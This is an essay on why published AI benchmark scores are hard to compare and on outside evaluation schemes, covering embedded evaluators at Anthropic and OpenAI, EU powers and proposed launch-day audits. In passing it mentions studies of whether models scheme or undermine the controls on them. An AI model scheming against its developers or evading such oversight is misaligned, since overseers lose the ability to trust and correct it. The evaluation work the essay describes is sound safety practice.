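In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain, who work at India's national identity authority, collected published benchmark scores. They found none on MMLU, MATH-500 or the older coding test HumanEval for the four models they counted as leading: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The change was quick. Earlier that year, Stanford HAI had named MMLU as a test that almost all leading developers report.

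Saturation is an obvious and good explanation for why developers have stopped publishing some benchmark scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, India's Sarvam-105B scored 11.2% and Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%. A table of saturated tests would have hidden that gap, because Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, which might suggest that it was close to the world's best.

However, developers haven't settled on a common set of replacements. Agarwal and Jain looked for scores on 30 benchmarks, not counting those for Indian languages. They found no scores from any of the four leading models on seven of these. Only GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, had scores from all three groups of models: the leaders, the foreign models of moderate size and the Indian ones.

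A blank in such a table may mean that the developer never ran the test, that it ran the test and disliked the result, or that the test doesn't suit the model. Agarwal and Jain say they can't distinguish these cases using the public record, so they can't say whether India's lack of scores on newer coding tests reflects weak models or missing documentation.

Missing scores also affect leading companies. By one account, Claude Opus 5 led on SWE-bench Pro but was missing from the results of three other coding tests because Anthropic hadn't published scores on them, so it looked weaker at coding than it was. One of those tests was Terminal-Bench 2.1, though Anthropic has reported an Opus 5 score on version 4.0. Another was DeepSWE, for which OpenAI later listed an Opus 5 score in its own launch table. A score that seems to be missing may therefore exist for another version of the test, and when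 a competitor supplies a missing score, the competitor has chosen the settings.

Leaving out scores can make a model appear to lead when it is no better than its rival. Suppose two equally good models take 20 benchmarks, and chance alone produces a gap between them on each, with a standard error of 3 points. If one developer publishes only the ten results most favorable to its model, that model will lead on about nine of them, and its average lead across the ten will be about 2.3 points. Every published score would be accurate. Publishing the other ten results would expose the problem immediately, while an independent rerun of the published tests would expose it only if the rerun produced new random variation.

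This is an extreme case, and nothing here shows that a developer has done it on purpose. A milder version could happen without any intent to mislead. A team that has spent months improving a model's coding will want to show coding tests, and it may sincerely believe that a test the model did badly on is a poor test.

Developers could remove much of the doubt by reporting the same benchmarks at every launch and explaining any change. When a developer drops a benchmark without explanation, other researchers have no stated reason to check. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it published its audit of the faulty tasks, which allowed other researchers to check them, and several did.

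## Can outsiders check a model without full publication?

A developer that won't publish sensitive details could still show them to a few trusted outsiders, who would then report publicly whether its claims are true. Anthropic takes this approach to safety. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can't share everything publicly because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions.

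Whether this could work for benchmark scores depends on what the evaluators examine and what they may publish.

### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete. The six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive information, but Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't block publication.

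METR's terms were worse for a review that its researchers agreed to write before the new arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three METR researchers worked only from the company's internal risk report, without the wider access that METR has now.

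A longer METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much more evaluators can learn from inside a company. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

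This study does use benchmark scores. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The second would matter to buyers because it would mean that launch tables make competitors' models look better than they are relative to Anthropic's. Eleven weeks inside the company didn't settle which explanation is right. The study also measures a trend across many models, so it can't confirm any single score in a launch table.

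Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

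In November, the chair of the House of Commons business and science committee asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but said Anthropic could still show them to a committee in confidence.

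Still, METR can publicly disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a lot of unpublished data, so someone with only the public version would have had much less evidence to work with.

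### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme that followed in November appears much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each gets the access that OpenAI thinks its assessment needs, which can include source code, training data and unfinished models.

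Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has the largest project with published staffing. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI won't confirm something.

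METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

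Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the clearest terms. For six weeks from early December, the nonprofit's staff can examine a handful of models, read their raw reasoning and review some of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any requests for further access. OpenAI can also request redactions, but its board's safety committee will receive the complete report. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment.

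OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results.

Transluce can't publish results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would hinder checks of launch scores because a model about to launch is still internal. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts go further by treating any unreleased "snapshot" of a model, and anything learned from it, as confidential. Suppose an assessor measures 70% on a coding test two weeks before launch, and OpenAI then releases a slightly different version. Under those terms, the assessor would need OpenAI's written permission to publish the 70% even after the launch. If OpenAI reported 75% in its own table, readers might never learn of the difference.

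### What governments can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model without the developer's consent, either to check that the developer is complying with the law or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR, which also works with the companies, provides technical help to the Commission's AI Office.

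The Act comes closer to covering benchmark scores than the voluntary arrangements do. Developers of the most powerful models must document their evaluation methods and results, and give them to the AI Office on request. An official could therefore find out how many attempts were behind a score reported at launch. But these powers are meant for checking compliance and risk, and Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish its findings. A hospital that doubts a score when choosing between two models can't order an evaluation.

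In the United States, the commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under the White House accord of 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors could start work before they have standards to check against. An audit of internal controls could in principle cover how staff produce benchmark scores, but the commitments Reuters described concern safety teams and controls, not the scores themselves.

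| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | Who can change the report | Who pays | Are capability scores covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, tools and staff | Anthropic can require redactions | METR takes no fee but uses free tokens | Only as a trend over time |
| Four partners at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records | OpenAI can request redactions | OpenAI offers pay, which Transluce declined | No |
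| European Commission | The model and, on request, its source code | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Public funds | Only to check compliance or risk |
| Auditors under the White House accord | No common standard yet | No common standard yet | The six companies | Not specifically |

These outside checks do very little to help someone compare two launch tables. Embedded evaluators are deliberately moving away from testing only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught some recent incidents, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, not just the model. METR had already taken this wider view in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to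 March 2026)* assesses the danger from AI agents working inside those companies.

That is a sensible use of scarce evaluators if the aim is safety. But checking launch scores takes much less access, because they describe the finished model. An auditor needs the model, the harness and the settings, not staff interviews or training records.

### Audits on launch day

One proposal is for outside auditors to produce all the scores in a model release. Its author wrote OpenAI's post on the faults in SWE-bench Verified and noticed while doing so how often developers had changed the way they ran the test. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks with a planning tool, then tested Claude 4 on all 500 without it. It averaged 25 runs for Claude Opus 4.6 and five for Opus 4.7. The scores therefore weren't strictly comparable even between Anthropic's own models.

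Under the proposal, a company would give the auditor access to a new model through an API at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted. The auditor would run them in a standard setup and, on request, in the company's own setup as well. It would commit in advance to publishing the results. Until such auditors exist, companies could agree on common methods, apply them to current and older models, and publish the results in a joint report.

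The computing seems affordable. Artificial Analysis measured an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task for Claude Fable 5.2. At those rates, five attempts at each of 150 tasks in two setups would cost about $40,000. The 1,500 attempts would take 1,100 hours one after another, but less than a day if the auditor ran 50 at a time. Twenty tests of that size would cost about $800,000, which is a lot for a nonprofit but little for a company launching a leading model.

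A week may still be too short, because it can take days to find out why a run went wrong. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in 2025, and expected that the models would have scored higher on benchmarks with more effort to draw out their abilities. If an auditor's score were ten points below the company's, the company would probably blame the auditor, and might be right. The two would then have to delay the launch or publish a disputed score.

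Publishing scores from both setups, as ARC Prize now does, would settle many of these disputes. But someone still has to design the standard setup, and a design that suits one company's models can lower another's scores. To keep a dispute from delaying the launch, an auditor could also set a deadline after which it publishes its score alongside the company's objection.

Private tests could leak from the auditor's computers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up a lot of credit for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. The May attempt failed, and METR believes that neither incident exposed anything sensitive, but it considered both near misses. An organisation that held several companies' private tests, along with access to their unreleased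 models, would be a much more attractive target.

Tests can also leak to the developer, because its servers receive every question that an auditor sends through the API. The proposal would let auditors run one company's private tests on other companies' models, and mentions the unpublished part of OpenAI's GDPval. If an auditor ran that part on a Claude model, OpenAI's private tasks would pass through a competitor's servers. OpenAI has offered some assessors "zero-data retention", a promise not to store what they send. ARC Prize did not run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because it lacked such a promise. Even with one, an auditor has to trust the company to honor it.

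Funding is another problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The launch-day proposal would spread the cost so that no auditor depended on a single funder.

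An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can still depend on them for access. If OpenAI declines a request from Transluce, the nonprofit can say so publicly but can't do the evaluation. A shared auditor would have a stronger position, because if a company stopped submitting models, its scores would be obviously missing from a list that included its competitors.

The proposal has two gaps that money wouldn't fix. Companies would still choose the tests, so they could request only those that favoured their models. Requiring the same list of tests at every launch would prevent this, and companies could still request extra ones. The submitted model might also differ from the one customers get, as happened with Llama 4 on Arena. The proposal acknowledges that it is hard to verify that the two are the same.

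An auditor could repeat a test on the public version after launch, but would detect only large differences from the version tested before launch. Suppose a model scores about 70% on 500 tasks, and variation in its answers to the same task accounts for two thirds of the score's variance, as in Miller's example. With one run before launch and one after, the scores would have to differ by almost 5 points to rule out chance. Running the test several times on each version would detect smaller differences but cost more.

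Companies also have little reason to volunteer while they all benefit from favourable self-reported numbers. The proposal cites Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. Carmakers first complained that no car could earn the top rating, but Volvo earned it five months later, and manufacturers now take part because good ratings sell cars. Something similar could happen with AI if one company started advertising its audited scores. Large customers, such as government departments, could speed this up by refusing to sign contracts without audited scores, which would give every bidder a reason to submit its model.

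### Publishing the evidence instead

The public still has to trust the judgement of even a good auditor. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could contribute. Readers could also tell whether an evaluator was thorough or went easy on the company, which they can't do if it publishes only a verdict. Cotra helped to write METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and admits that it left out the prompts and code behind the analysis, so even sympathetic evaluators don't fully meet her standard.

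Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where she thinks companies' claims are too vague to verify. Benchmark scores are much more precise, and outsiders can check them by repeating the test, so the case for publication is stronger for benchmark scores than for claims about that risk.

The history of the benchmarks supports her argument. Several groups could check OpenAI's findings on the public SWE-bench tasks, while the extent of the errors in FrontierMath's mostly private problems came out only after 18 months. Public tasks can end up in training data, but a developer can publish its settings and task-by-task results without that risk. The auditor would then inspect only what has to stay secret.

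Transluce itself says that embedded assessments can't replace public transparency. Hugging Face is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic's models, and its head of policy, Irene Solaiman, says in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a test is repeatable, a later evaluator can find an earlier one's mistakes, even if the company chose both evaluators.

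Even with full publication, only a few dozen research groups and the developer's competitors can check a model in practice. Some tests cost thousands of dollars per run, and few people can set up an agentic coding test properly. Publication still has a big advantage over embedded evaluation, because the developer doesn't choose who checks the model.

### Running the model yourself

Open weights allow the most direct check. An outsider who downloads a model can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see the questions. ARC Prize could test such a model on its private puzzles without worrying about data retention. The developer also can't change or withdraw the copy, so another researcher could repeat the test years later on the same version.

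Even when a model's weights are public, many evaluators will rent access because the largest models need expensive hardware, and the choice of host can affect the scores. Evaluators therefore have to name the host when they publish a result, or the hardware and software if they ran the model themselves. The weights also don't include the developer's harness or show whether the test questions were in the training data.

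Some tests are too demanding for most outsiders even when they have the weights. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to estimate how much harm a malicious user could do with them. It asked outside assessors to review the methods and results rather than repeat the work, because few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the equipment and skill to do so. OpenAI changed the final procedure on their advice, and published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others.

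Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't release the weights of their leading models. Releasing them would give away the companies' main product and let users strip out the safeguards, so open weights are unlikely to settle disputes about who is ahead. A developer could provide some of the benefit of open weights by keeping the exact version it tested available through its API for a year or two, with the original settings. Outsiders could then try to reproduce the launch scores without guessing whether the model had changed.
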